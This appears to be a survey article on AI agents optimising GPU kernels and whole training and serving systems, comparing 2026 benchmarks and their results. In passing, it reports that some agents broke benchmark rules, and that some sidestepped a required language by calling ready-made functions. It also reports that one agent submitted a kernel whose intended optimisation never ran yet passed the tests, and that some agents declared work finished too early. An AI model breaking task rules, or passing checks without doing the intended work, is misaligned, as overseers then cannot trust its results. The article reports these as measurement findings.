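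The hard part is keeping the matrix units supplied with data. The kernel has to fetch the next tile while it multiplies the current one, and the best way to do this changes with each chip generation. Most of the tests below use Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200, which has new matrix instructions and special hardware for copying data. Qu and colleagues note that no library kernel yet uses these features for most fused or low-precision operations, which leaves agents a lot of room to improve on existing kernels.

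### Write, compile, test, profile, revise

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a prompt of a few lines. The model had to measure an existing kernel and then, without looking at that kernel's code, write one at least 1.2 times as fast. It ran in Claude Code and had access to B200 GPUs, but no ready-made tests, reference documents or procedure for writing kernels.

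One task was the forward pass of Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention. The kernel to beat, which an agent system had written in a contest, took 125.1 microseconds. The agent wrote a slow, simple version to check its results against, then worked for 8.9 hours without help.

| Hours | Change | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First version, in Triton | 302 |
| 1.3 | Rewritten in CUDA, guided by a profiler | 165 |
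| By 4.2 | More overlap between operations | 153.8 |
| After 4.2 | Moved to Blackwell's new matrix instructions | 235 |
| 6.2 | Different parts of the chip work on different stages | Below 125.1 |
| 8.9 | Final version | 95.6 to 97.3 |

The agent changed its approach when its measurements suggested that the current one could not get much faster. For example, it estimated that the Triton version could not run in less than about 146 microseconds. The first version with the new matrix instructions was 53% slower than the one before it, so an agent that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded the design that eventually performed best.

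In another task, the backward pass of attention, the agent made more than a dozen versions in 1.4 hours but only cut the running time from about 1,320 to 1,278 microseconds. It then switched off one part of the kernel to see how much time that part took. The result suggested that two data transfers were sharing a buffer, so one blocked the other. Giving each its own buffer cut the time to 1,166 microseconds. When Chen, Peng and colleagues timed the kernel again under uniform conditions, it took 1,321 microseconds, against 1,676 for the expert-written FlashAttention-4.

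They also added an instruction to use Nvidia's profiler, which raised the speedup on all three tasks they tried, from 1.08 to 1.28, from 0.90 to 1.17 and from 1.32 to 1.65. With only one run per task, some of the gain could be luck. Budanaz and colleagues found no such gain, but they tested weaker, open-weight models.

### From KernelBench to harder tests

In early 2025, even reasoning models usually failed to beat ordinary PyTorch on the KernelBench benchmark. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), an early outside study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, removed 45 unsuitable tasks and added 14 from newer AI workloads such as DeepSeek-V3. PyTorch's developers later announced KernelFalcon, an agent system that produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. It stops at the first correct kernel, so this result does not measure speed.

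The speed of agent-written code improved soon afterwards. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on the 100 KernelBench tasks that combine several operations. With 15 attempts per task, their agent produced code that ran faster than ordinary PyTorch on 95 to 99% of the tasks and faster than PyTorch's compiler on 74 to 77%. With the model GLM-5, the arithmetic mean speedup was 22×, the geometric mean 2.7× and the median 1.7×.

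The newer benchmarks draw their tasks from software that people use now. For SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of code from 124 AI models, then selected 209 of the benchmark's 235 tasks from them. Of these, 46 compute gradients for training, and 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The remaining 26 tasks come from FlashInfer-Bench, which is based on recordings of the operations that run when popular software serves language models.

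FlashInfer-Bench also supplied the tasks for a contest at the 2026 MLSys conference. A University of Washington team, SyFI (2026), won first place among fully agent-written entries on Gated DeltaNet. The team reports that no human wrote or edited any of the code.

In KernelBench-Mega, agents must fuse a whole block of a model into one kernel. PulseAugur's *Claude Opus 4.8 leads KernelBench-Mega benchmark, outperforming NVIDIA GPUs* reports that Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of up to 19.4 times on B200. Feedbagel's *KernelBench-Mega* gives an example of a 19.35-times speedup over optimised PyTorch and highlights a text-generation task. When a model generates one token at a time, each operation is very short, so much of the gain probably comes from not having to launch many separate kernels.

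### The strongest results

Amazon's CompoundingKernel starts each SOL-ExecBench task from the PyTorch code alone. An agent called the controller reads a database of the correct kernels written so far, picks one and suggests a change. Another agent makes the change, and the new kernel can enter the database only if it passes correctness tests run outside the model. All the agents use Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand sessions ran at once across the 235 tasks.

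The controller may build on a slow kernel if its design is promising. On one low-precision task, the best speedup so far was 9.71x when the controller asked for a new way to compute attention. The first attempt reached only 1.52x. The next agent found that the kernel was running out of registers, the chip's fastest storage, and got it to 7.10x. A third agent combined the new attention code with parts of the best kernel at that point, which had a speedup of 12.93x, and reached 13.97x. The search eventually reached 27.36x. On 75 of the 235 tasks, the path to the final best kernel included one that was more than 10% slower than the best at the time.

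Nvidia's site checked all 235 final kernels and timed the 209 that Amazon published, so this result does not rely on the developers' own measurements. The site also provides estimates for a perfect kernel. Dividing the actual speedup by the perfect one gives a rough share of the hardware limit:

| Tasks | Speedup over baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Share of the limit | SOL-ExecBench score |
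|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 single operations | 4.04 | about 10 | about 40% | 0.82 |
| 82 fused operations | 3.62 | about 10 | about 36% | 0.82 |
| 33 low-precision operations | 9.19 | about 38 | about 24% | 0.91 |

The group with the highest score is the furthest from the maximum speed. It scored well because its baseline was so slow that a kernel at a quarter of the maximum speed closed most of the gap. The system did worst on plain matrix multiplication and complete layers, and two of its kernels were slower than the baseline. Other teams had faster kernels on 120 of the 209 tasks, although on 11 November 2026 Amazon led all three leaderboards it entered. ForgeKernel, a system from some of the JustGoal researchers, led the fourth leaderboard, for FlashInfer-Bench tasks, on 30 October. *ForgeKernel* (2026) gives the system's average speedup as 5.54.

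People contributed to Amazon's result by approving changes to the harness, choosing which kernels to submit, and assigning more agents to tasks where the system was close behind the leader. But the agents did not see their official scores or any existing kernels for the tasks.

The first 2% of the kernels tested brought 81% of the total gain in score, so a much smaller search would have achieved most of the improvement. Qu and colleagues also compared the controller with a formula for choosing which kernel to work on. Given equal time, the controller did better on 35 of 38 tasks because it tested more kernels, not because it chose them better. It made 2.4 times as many correct attempts in that time, and it did better on only 15 tasks when both made the same number of attempts.

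JustGoal used far less search, with one session for each combination of operation and input size. Its kernels beat the best open-source library kernel on eight of ten operations, with average speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times. On Kimi Delta Attention the two were about equal (0.99), and on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4 JustGoal's kernels ran at only 0.77 times the speed of the experts' kernel. These libraries are a harder baseline than PyTorch because people maintain them to be fast. Specialised agent systems had also published kernels for nine operations, and JustGoal's were faster on five of them.

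### Do agents lack ideas or skill?

A kernel can be slow because its design is poor or because a good design was poorly implemented. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using 26 operations for which experts had written fast kernels. Agents wrote their own versions in Triton for a B200 GPU, once with only the task description and once with an explanation of the experts' design, but not their code.

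One task is the matrix step in Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimiser. A direct version updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times and multiplies the large matrix twice per update, for ten large products in total. The experts' design first works out the combined effect of several updates on a smaller square matrix. It needs only four large products: one to create the square matrix, one to apply the first two updates, one to create a fresh square matrix that limits rounding errors, and one to apply the last three updates. The extra work on square matrices takes less computation than the large products it replaces, partly because the square matrices are symmetric and the kernel has to compute only half of each.

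Scores in the table are speeds relative to the experts' kernels, calculated from the averages that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Without the experts' design | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts on average without help, and the other four models were far behind them. Opus 4.8 matched the experts once it was given the design, so a large part of its shortfall came from a lack of ideas. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 gained much less. Their shortfall came more from trouble implementing the design, and some of their kernels were incorrect, which lowers their averages. Li and colleagues also gave the three strongest models the advice in stages. Most of Astra's gain came from the basic algorithm. The other two gained more from advice on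 low-level techniques than from advice on how data should move through the kernel.

The Muon task also exposes a weakness in hardware-limit scores. Because the better algorithm does less work, some kernels ran faster than the "limit" calculated from the PyTorch code. Li and colleagues therefore did not use such scores.

### Why the Alibaba results were so weak

Yang and colleagues built the Atrex-Bench benchmark from recordings of Alibaba's servers. It has 30 operations with 440 input shapes in total, and weights each operation by its share of GPU time. Attention has 36% of the weight and a common normalisation step has 2.5%, even though that step accounts for 56 of the shapes. Speeding up an operation that uses little GPU time therefore hardly changes the score, just as it would hardly change Alibaba's costs.

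| Model | Correct | Share of hardware limit, weighted | Speed relative to deployed kernel, median operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 10.7% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82% | 4.3% | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46% | 1.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

In the last column, Opus 4.7 practically matched Alibaba's deployed kernels on its median operation, counting only the operations it got right. Without weighting, GPT-5.5's median operation reached 12.9% of the limit at 0.85 times the deployed speed, which suggests that the deployed kernels themselves reached only about 15%. This is a rough estimate, because dividing one median by another isn't exact. But it means that a score of 10.7% of the limit is a larger share of what Alibaba's engineers had achieved.

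The agents were much weaker when arithmetic was the bottleneck. Opus 4.7's median kernel reached 21% of the limit for operations that depend mainly on memory bandwidth, but 0.9% for those that depend mainly on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 scored higher overall because it reached 7.4% on the arithmetic-dependent operations, which carry the most weight.

The programming language also made the test harder. Agents had to write in FlyDSL, which hardly appears in the models' training data, for an undisclosed non-Nvidia chip. Some agents avoided FlyDSL by calling ready-made functions. Qwen3.7-Max got 23 operations completely right, but the chip spent most of its time running FlyDSL code on only 11 of them.

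Yang and colleagues then built an agent with a library of 298 reference-kernel files and 244 documents on optimisation. In a case study, it raised a stronger model's share of the limit from 28% to 42% and produced attention kernels faster than Alibaba's own. The study covers only a few operations, but it suggests that the weakness was partly due to a lack of knowledge.

By contrast, Qu and colleagues made their agents read a guide and reference documents and found no gain in speed. Opus 5.5 already had extensive knowledge of Nvidia GPUs, and it rarely opened the documents when they were optional. Documents seem to help when they contain information the model lacks, such as a description of an unfamiliar programming language or an expert's design for the specific task.

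### Comparing the results

Differences between models explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were older than most of the models behind the strong results. In JustGoal's main model comparison, which covered 12 tasks, the average speed was 0.51 times that of existing kernels with Opus 4.8, 0.67 times with Opus 5 and 1.18 times with Fable 5.1. The prompt was the same each time, so changing the model alone could move the average from slower than existing kernels to faster.

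The choice of baseline can change a reported speedup far more than that. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a mixture-of-experts kernel that ran 92.68 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel in FlashInfer, a widely used library, was already 47.08 times as fast as PyTorch, so the agents' kernel was about twice as fast as the library's. In the contest's official timing, it was 1.71 times as fast as the library's. GPT-6 Astra's kernels in D2K-Bench were about 48 times as fast as PyTorch but only 1.15 times as fast as the experts'. *KernelShift* (2026) compares agents across generations of hardware. Its baseline is always an expert's kernel on the same machine, so a faster chip doesn't inflate the result.

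The choice of input shapes also affects the measured speedup. Another of Luo and colleagues' kernels picks the 2,048 most relevant tokens in a text. If the text has fewer tokens than that, the kernel can return all of them, while the PyTorch version still computes and ranks every score. This shortcut was possible in 69 of the 128 test cases and gave speedups of up to 5,366 times. It is a legitimate improvement, but its value depends on how often the texts are that short.

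Covering many shapes is harder than covering one. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared their minimal prompt with their reconstruction of Kernel Design Agents, a harness that adds tests, reference material and a fixed procedure. Both used Fable 5.1 on the same four operations:

| Harness | One shape at a time | All shapes in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Kernel Design Agents | 1.12 | 0.97 |

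The figures are speeds relative to existing kernels. When one run had to cover every shape, neither harness beat those kernels on average. The specialised harness helped only in that case, perhaps because it organised the work better. A company whose model runs with a few fixed shapes can therefore expect more from an agent than a library that has to support everyone can.

The tests also differ a lot in effort. Luo and colleagues' agents used about 1.9 billion tokens on three kernels, and people who wrote none of the code redirected them when they got stuck. Li and colleagues allowed 350 turns per task. No one has run the strong and weak tests with the same models, language and budget, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each difference contributes.

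### Do the gains survive in a running model?

A kernel can be faster in a test and still slow down the model it was written for. Zeng and colleagues describe a kernel, written by an agent for a layer of an image model, that gave a large speedup in isolation but made the whole model slower. The isolated test started with the inputs in the GPU's main memory, and the new kernel was better at reading them from there. In the model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the chip's cache. The original code therefore ran faster than it had in the test, and the new kernel's advantage no longer helped.

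SOL-ExecBench, Atrex-Bench and JustGoal all clear the cache before each measurement so that a kernel doesn't appear unrealistically fast when a test repeats the same input. But clearing the cache also creates the conditions that misled the agent in Zeng and colleagues' example.

Other problems also appear only in the full model. A kernel that reads slightly past the end of its data may cause no visible harm in a small test but crash a program whose memory is laid out differently. A kernel for processing a prompt may not work when the model generates its answer one token at a time.

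Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a kernel only if it makes the complete model faster. Their agent sped up all ten models they tested, by a geometric mean of 3.91 times on an A100 (an older Nvidia GPU) and 6.98 times on an H100. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch, and the largest gains came from models that use alternatives to standard attention. For the four standard language models, the means were 2.2 and 2.5 times. Before optimisation, Mamba 2.8B, one of the other models, took 1,446 milliseconds on the H100 but 959 on the slower A100, so something other than the GPU's speed was probably slowing it down. The agent's attention kernels were competitive with expert ones in some settings and slower in others.

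Agents can make real models faster, but a model that already uses good kernels has less to gain. Qu and colleagues expect speedups much smaller than 4.40× in real serving software, where they have not yet tested their kernels. If attention takes 36% of GPU time, as in Alibaba's figures, doubling its speed saves 18% of the total.

### Kernels in production at Google and Meta

Google has used an agent's work in its own training runs. Its AlphaEvolve system, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to code and keeps those that score best in automatic tests. For a kernel used to train Gemini, it found a better rule for dividing matrix multiplications into tiles. Google reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than its engineers' rule had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for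 about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving is small compared with benchmark speedups, but it is worth a lot in a run of that size, and engineers had already optimised the system.

Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, Meta's own chip. Its developers report that it cuts kernel development time from weeks to hours. This may matter more than making kernels a few percent faster, since each new type of chip needs its own kernels and few engineers know how to write them. As with AlphaEvolve, the company that built the system also measured its benefits.

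Google's MaxKernel writes TPU kernels in a language called Pallas. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 50 tasks of *JAXBench* (2026), where the baseline is code from XLA, Google's standard compiler. When the model wrote 100 kernels per task without seeing any results, it produced a correct one for only 10 tasks, whereas an agent that could compile, test, profile and revise its code solved 48 in a typical run. Taking the best of five runs gave correct kernels for all 50 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.62 times, though 16 were no faster than the compiler's code.

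Human-written kernels exist for eight of the tasks. The introduction to *MaxKernel* gives average speedups of 2.32 for the agent and 2.02 for the humans, while its detailed results give 2.69 and 2.43:

| Operation | Human-written kernel | Best of five MaxKernel runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
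| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |

The agent's lead depends on a single operation, paged attention. Without it, the agent's average would be 2.36 and the humans' 2.43. People wrote these production kernels for real use, but Google's team timed them as separate tasks, not in a live service.

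The most practical result may be MaxKernel's fix for a newer version of the ragged paged attention kernel, which was crashing and freezing on some inputs. Speed was not the goal, but the fix caused almost no slowdown.

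## Can agents improve whole training and serving systems over many hours?

Speeding up a complete training or serving system usually takes longer than writing a kernel, because the agent first has to get the system running and each trial takes more time. Infrathon (Hu et al., November 2026) gave six models up to 24 hours per task, and most runs were still improving in the second half. Results on two other 2026 benchmarks were less encouraging. On one, the best model scored 37%, and on the other, every agent did worse than an automatic parameter search. Much of the difference comes from how the benchmarks score agents, how long the agents had and how old the models were.

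### The systems that agents had to speed up

Agents get 12 hours for each of Infrathon's 11 operator tasks, and 24 hours for each of its 5 module tasks and 9 system tasks. The table lists the system tasks and the number of GPUs available to the agent.

| System task | Score | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B learns from an equally large model that sees extra medical text | Accuracy points gained per hour | 2 |
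| Qwen3-1.7B learns mathematics from Qwen3-4B | Accuracy points gained per hour | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B learns household tasks by reinforcement learning | Success-rate points gained per hour | 2 |
| The image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 learns from two teachers | Share of the quality gap to the teachers closed per hour | 2 |
| The video model Wan2.2 learns from a reward model | Fixed training jobs completed per hour | 2 |
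| Qwen3-8B writes text while a helper model guesses ahead | Tokens per second | 1 |
| LLaDA, which refines its text in several passes, answers questions | Useful tokens per second | 1 |
| StreamDiffusionV2 edits live video | Frames per second, adjusted for delay | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B serves many coding agents at once | Valid agent steps per minute | 2 |

All five training tasks start from an already trained model, and the largest language model among them has 4 billion parameters. The first three scores are in points per hour, which rise when the GPUs process examples faster, but also when the model learns more from each example. ATTUNE's rules exclude the second kind of gain, so its speedups and these scores don't measure quite the same skill.

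### Which agents did best

| Level | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Modules | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Systems | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total wins | 25 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank score of 91.2 out of 100, followed by Astra with 75.2, Sol with 54.4 and Qwen with 40.8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (30.4) and GLM 5.3 Flash (8.0) won no tasks.

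Each result comes from a single run, so a narrow win could easily be luck. For example, Qwen won the agent-serving task by 2%, with 154 steps per minute to Claude's 151. But luck is unlikely to explain Claude's 17 wins, because six equally good models would win about four tasks each. The ranks don't measure how much faster the systems became.

### What the extra hours brought

After a quarter of the time budget (6 hours per system), Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2. At the halfway point, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at every later check, so stopping at 6 hours would have changed which model ranked first.

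In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the run. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. Some improvements came after hours without progress. On one task, Qwen's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether one long run was better than several short ones. Astra and Claude attempted two tasks at each level, both in one full-length run and in four runs a quarter as long, which used the same total GPU-hours. The last column below gives the best short run's score as a percentage of the long run's. The second column shows how long a typical full run took to come within 10% of its final score, across all 25 tasks and six models.

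| Level | Median time to 90% of final score | Length of a short run | Best of four short runs, relative to one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 3.0 hours | 3 hours | 102.6% |
| Modules | 2.8 hours | 6 hours | 96.9% |
| Systems | 9.8 hours | 6 hours | 77.3% |

A 6-hour run on a system therefore ended well before a typical agent had done most of its work. The single 24-hour run did better than the four 6-hour runs in all four system comparisons. One likely reason is that agents need time to get started. If an agent takes four hours to get a training job running and understand it, a 24-hour run leaves 20 hours for improvements, while four 6-hour runs leave two hours each, and none can build on what the others found. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

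The results for operators and modules are too close to show a clear advantage, especially with only two tasks per level. They also don't show how the models differed. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on both operator tasks and one module task. Short runs can also be done in parallel, so a team with a deadline might prefer four results after 6 hours to one after 24.

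An agent may be able to hand over a long job to a fresh session instead of finishing it in one. In a small trial in *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents write down what they had tried, what had worked and what they would try next. A fresh session then continued from the changed code and these notes. All eight second sessions made the program faster, by 2% to 148%. However, the trial covered only two tasks, and some of the gain may come from the extra time.

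### A codec that beat the human design

The most detailed Infrathon result concerns a codec, a program that compresses data and restores it. Some video models keep a large cache of attention data about the frames they have already generated. The agent had to compress this cache without spoiling the video. Claude's codec shrinks the cache by a factor of 19.9, compared with 6.8 for Quant-VideoGen, the human design it had to beat.

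The uncompressed cache uses 16 bits per number. Quant-VideoGen groups similar tokens, subtracts the centre of each group and rounds the remainder to one of three values, which it stores in 2 bits. Group centres, scales and other extra data bring the total to about 2.3 bits per number (16/6.8). Claude's codec needs about 0.8 bits per number (16/19.9).

A codec can use less than one bit per number because some values are more common than others. Claude's codec also groups similar tokens, but then transforms the remainders so that a few numbers in each carry most of the variation. Many of the others round to zero, and an entropy coder, which gives common values the shortest codes, can store each zero in a fraction of a bit.

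| Claude's submission | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Store each number in 4 bits | 5.80 |
| 7 | Grouping, transformation and entropy coding | 14.07 |
| 8 | Coarser rounding | 17.66 |
| 16 | Choose the rounding of many numbers jointly | 21.90 |
| 22 | Compress the extra data and adjust the rounding for each part of the attention layer | 28.45 |

The score combines compression with video quality. The human-designed codec gets 6.82, so Claude's first valid version was worse. Its later gains came from techniques long used in data compression, so Claude's achievement was choosing, combining and tuning them for this cache.

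Hu and colleagues then tested both codecs on 200 new samples for each of two video models. Claude's codec compressed every sample more and improved average picture quality. On one of the models, LongCat-Video, the time spent restoring the cache rose from 18.5 to 102.4 seconds per video, because that model restores each compressed cache about 56 times. Faster compression offset most of this increase, so a whole video took 1,760 seconds instead of 1,734. The task limited running time but gave no credit for finishing faster than the limit, so the agent had little reason to avoid slow decoding.

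### Testing the wrong code and stopping too early

Apart from a few submissions that broke the rules, the Infrathon logs show two kinds of mistake. The first is a speed test that doesn't run the new code. Qwen compared 20 versions of a kernel, but every trial reused the same stored program. Qwen noticed the problem, cleared the stored copy and repeated the comparison. GLM edited one function while its tests called another with the same name. Sol submitted a kernel that was supposed to fetch data early but never did. The kernel still passed the public tests because its output was correct.

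The second mistake is to declare the work finished too soon. Hu and colleagues picked out three runs in which the harness made an agent continue and the score then rose, by 7%, 14% and 25%. They don't say how often this happened. Taking more actions didn't always produce a better result either. On one kernel, GLM took 1,715 actions and reached 118 TFLOP/s, while Qwen took 884 and reached 296.

*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that careful measurement separated stronger models from weaker ones. It compared three models on one task, which was to train a small language model to predict text better within a fixed compute budget. When one of Claude Opus 5's changes seemed to slow training, Opus found that the edit had forced the program to recompile. It repeated the test under equal conditions and kept the change, which improved the predictions at almost the same speed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro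 often changed several things at once and could not tell which one had mattered. Qwen3.7-Max changed one thing at a time, but many of the differences it measured were no larger than the noise.

### Why a strong model scored only 37%

Φ-Bench has 85 tasks from real training and serving software, each tested on one Nvidia H20 GPU. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of eight models.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
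|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or speed up a kernel | 55 | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Build or speed up a feature across several files | 20 | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| Optimise a system end to end | 10 | 63% | 56% | 2% |
| All tasks | 85 | 37% | 28% | 13% |

The scoring rule is unusually strict. A task that asks for a working feature gives full marks if the code passes every test and nothing otherwise. A task that asks for speed gives nothing unless the agent beats the reference solution. If the agent's speedup is s and the reference's is r, then for s above r

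score = ln(s/r) / ln(r), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the reference is 1.5 times as fast as the starting code. On Φ-Bench, an agent that also reaches 1.5 scores 0, one that reaches 1.8 scores 0.45, and one that reaches 2.25 scores 1. On RE-Bench, matching the reference scores 1. Agents can therefore often match the reference and still have a low Φ-Bench average.

By the same rule, Opus 5's 63% on end-to-end tasks is a strong result. If the reference speedup is 1.5, that score corresponds to a speedup of 1.94. But the tasks labelled "end to end" are quite different from one another. One published example times a single attention call, which Infrathon would probably class as an operator task. The text-prediction task mixes engineering with research on how the model learns.

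The low scores on tasks that span several files may partly reflect a lack of time. Hu and colleagues checked Φ-Bench's settings and found that all 20 of these tasks have a 1.5-hour limit. The longest limit for any task is 6 hours.

Results also differ a lot by subject. Opus 5 scored 56% on training and 57% on data input and output, but no model exceeded 5.4% on hardware and edge devices. Ding, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand hardware well enough. That may be right, but strong reference solutions would also produce scores near zero, and the average subject has only about nine tasks.

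### Good servers, found and then lost

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents one H100 and two hours to build a fast server for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Separate scenarios measure the delay before the first token, the time for each later token, requests served per second under heavy load, and a balance of all three. The server must keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on a set of test questions. The table gives speedups over a plain PyTorch server.

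| Method | Overall | First token | Later tokens | Heavy load | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, an automatic parameter search | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 15 agents | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| vLLM with default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 19.02 | 1.27 |

vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models, and SMAC tuned its settings for the same two hours. Under heavy load, every agent's average was below vLLM's defaults. SMAC's was slightly below them too, so those defaults were already hard to improve. Only searches that could also use other serving programs did much better, with a speedup of 89.

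Agents identified most of the relevant techniques but tested few. They mentioned storing the model in fewer bits in 96% of runs and delivered a vLLM server in 94%, but in the median run they tried only one set of non-default vLLM settings in two hours. An agent that tries only one configuration has little advantage over a parameter search, even if it can rewrite anything.

Agents also lost good results, because only the server running at the end counted. A failed run scored 1, the same as plain PyTorch. Of 180 runs, 63 failed because the server didn't work, lost too much accuracy or broke the rules. Opus 4.7 passed in only 5 of its 12 runs. Yeon and colleagues then told it to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, keep a log and reserve the last 15 minutes for checking. With these instructions, it passed in 11 of 12 runs, and its overall speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher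 than Sonnet's. GPT-5.4 gained much less from the same instructions, rising from 5.08 to 5.51.

The rule that only the last server counts also helps to explain why more time helped in Infrathon but not in InferenceBench. In InferenceBench, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an overall speedup of 2.42 with one hour, 3.37 with two and 3.24 with eight. Infrathon's grader keeps the best valid score, so a later mistake can't lower it, whereas every further change in InferenceBench puts a working server at risk. An engineer who saves each good version is in a situation closer to Infrathon's.

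InferenceBench and Infrathon also tested different models. The newest models in InferenceBench were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it tested longer budgets only with Claude 4.5 models. Infrathon used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. InferenceBench is therefore better evidence of how agents lose good work than of what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

Tests on ordinary software show how much the starting code affects the result. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 140 real speed improvements to popular open-source projects. The experts' changes gained 10.9% on average, while the best agent, which used the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 2.3%. Even the experts' figure is uncertain, since Budanaz and colleagues cite an audit in which only 11 of the 140 changes kept a clear speedup. Cui and colleagues instead used 12 programs that were slow by design, and their seven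 combinations of model and harness reached average speedups of 3.1 to 9.9 times. No combination was the best on more than four programs. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) presents *MicroPerf-Bench*, a set of 65 tasks on systems made of many small services. The best agent scored 42 out of 100, and many failed attempts produced correct code that made no measurable difference to the system's speed.

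### From one GPU to sixteen

Most of these tests use one or two GPUs, so they reveal little about communication between machines. MLScale, part of HPCAgent-Bench, uses up to 16 GPUs on four nodes. Its 20 tasks are operations used in large models, such as attention, sending tokens to experts or one step of the Adam optimiser. The agent decides how the GPUs work together and writes all the communication code.

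Budanaz and colleagues score each answer by its parallel efficiency:

efficiency = baseline time on one GPU / (number of GPUs × agent's time on all of them)

If PyTorch takes 160 milliseconds on one GPU and the agent's code takes 12.5 on 16, the efficiency is 160/(16 × 12.5), or 0.8. The more common method replaces PyTorch's time with the agent's own time on one GPU, which can give slow code a high score. A program that takes 400 milliseconds on one GPU and 25 on 16 would score 1.0 by that method, but only 0.4 against PyTorch. This formula applies when the amount of work stays fixed, but MLScale also runs tests in which the work grows with the number of GPUs.

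Given written advice on AMD's communication library, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B wrote code that beat PyTorch's own distributed version on 8 of 11 operations at 16 GPUs and was 1.56 times as fast on average. Code from OSS-120B and Kimi-K2.7 ran at only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. One program that Qwen wrote without the advice failed on 16 GPUs, where PyTorch's version worked, and tests on a few GPUs can miss such faults.

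### The distance to a frontier training run

| Test | GPUs for the code being optimised | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| Φ-Bench | 1 | 1.5 to 6 hours |
| InferenceBench | 1 | 2 hours |
| Infrathon, system tasks | 1 or 2 | 24 hours |
| Infrathon, largest operator task | 8 | 12 hours |
| MLScale | 1 to 16 | 50 million tokens |

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, a thousand times as many as the largest test in the table used, and some clusters are larger. ATTUNE's runs used 64 to 128 GPUs, so Meta's run used at least 125 times as many. The 150 Infrathon runs had a combined budget of 11,376 GPU-hours, which 16,000 GPUs would use in 43 minutes.

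Some of the hardest decisions don't arise in small tests. Infrathon's 4-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB for its parameters, gradients and optimiser data, at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on a single H100. The agent therefore doesn't have to split the model into pipeline stages or decide which traffic should cross the slow links between nodes, though these choices can determine most of the speed of a frontier run.

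Hardware failures are also almost absent. Llama 3's training had about one failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, all of Infrathon's runs together would have about a one in five chance of a single failure. An agent could therefore do well on every task without having to recover a job from a broken machine or find a GPU that was slowing down the rest.

Trial and error also takes much more compute at frontier scale. A five-minute trial on 16,000 GPUs uses about 1,300 GPU-hours. Claude needed 22 submissions to reach its final codec, and that many trials would use about 29,000. On a frontier run, an agent would have to run most of its experiments on a small part of the cluster and predict which gains would hold at full size.

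## How do agents compare with human ML engineers on the same task?

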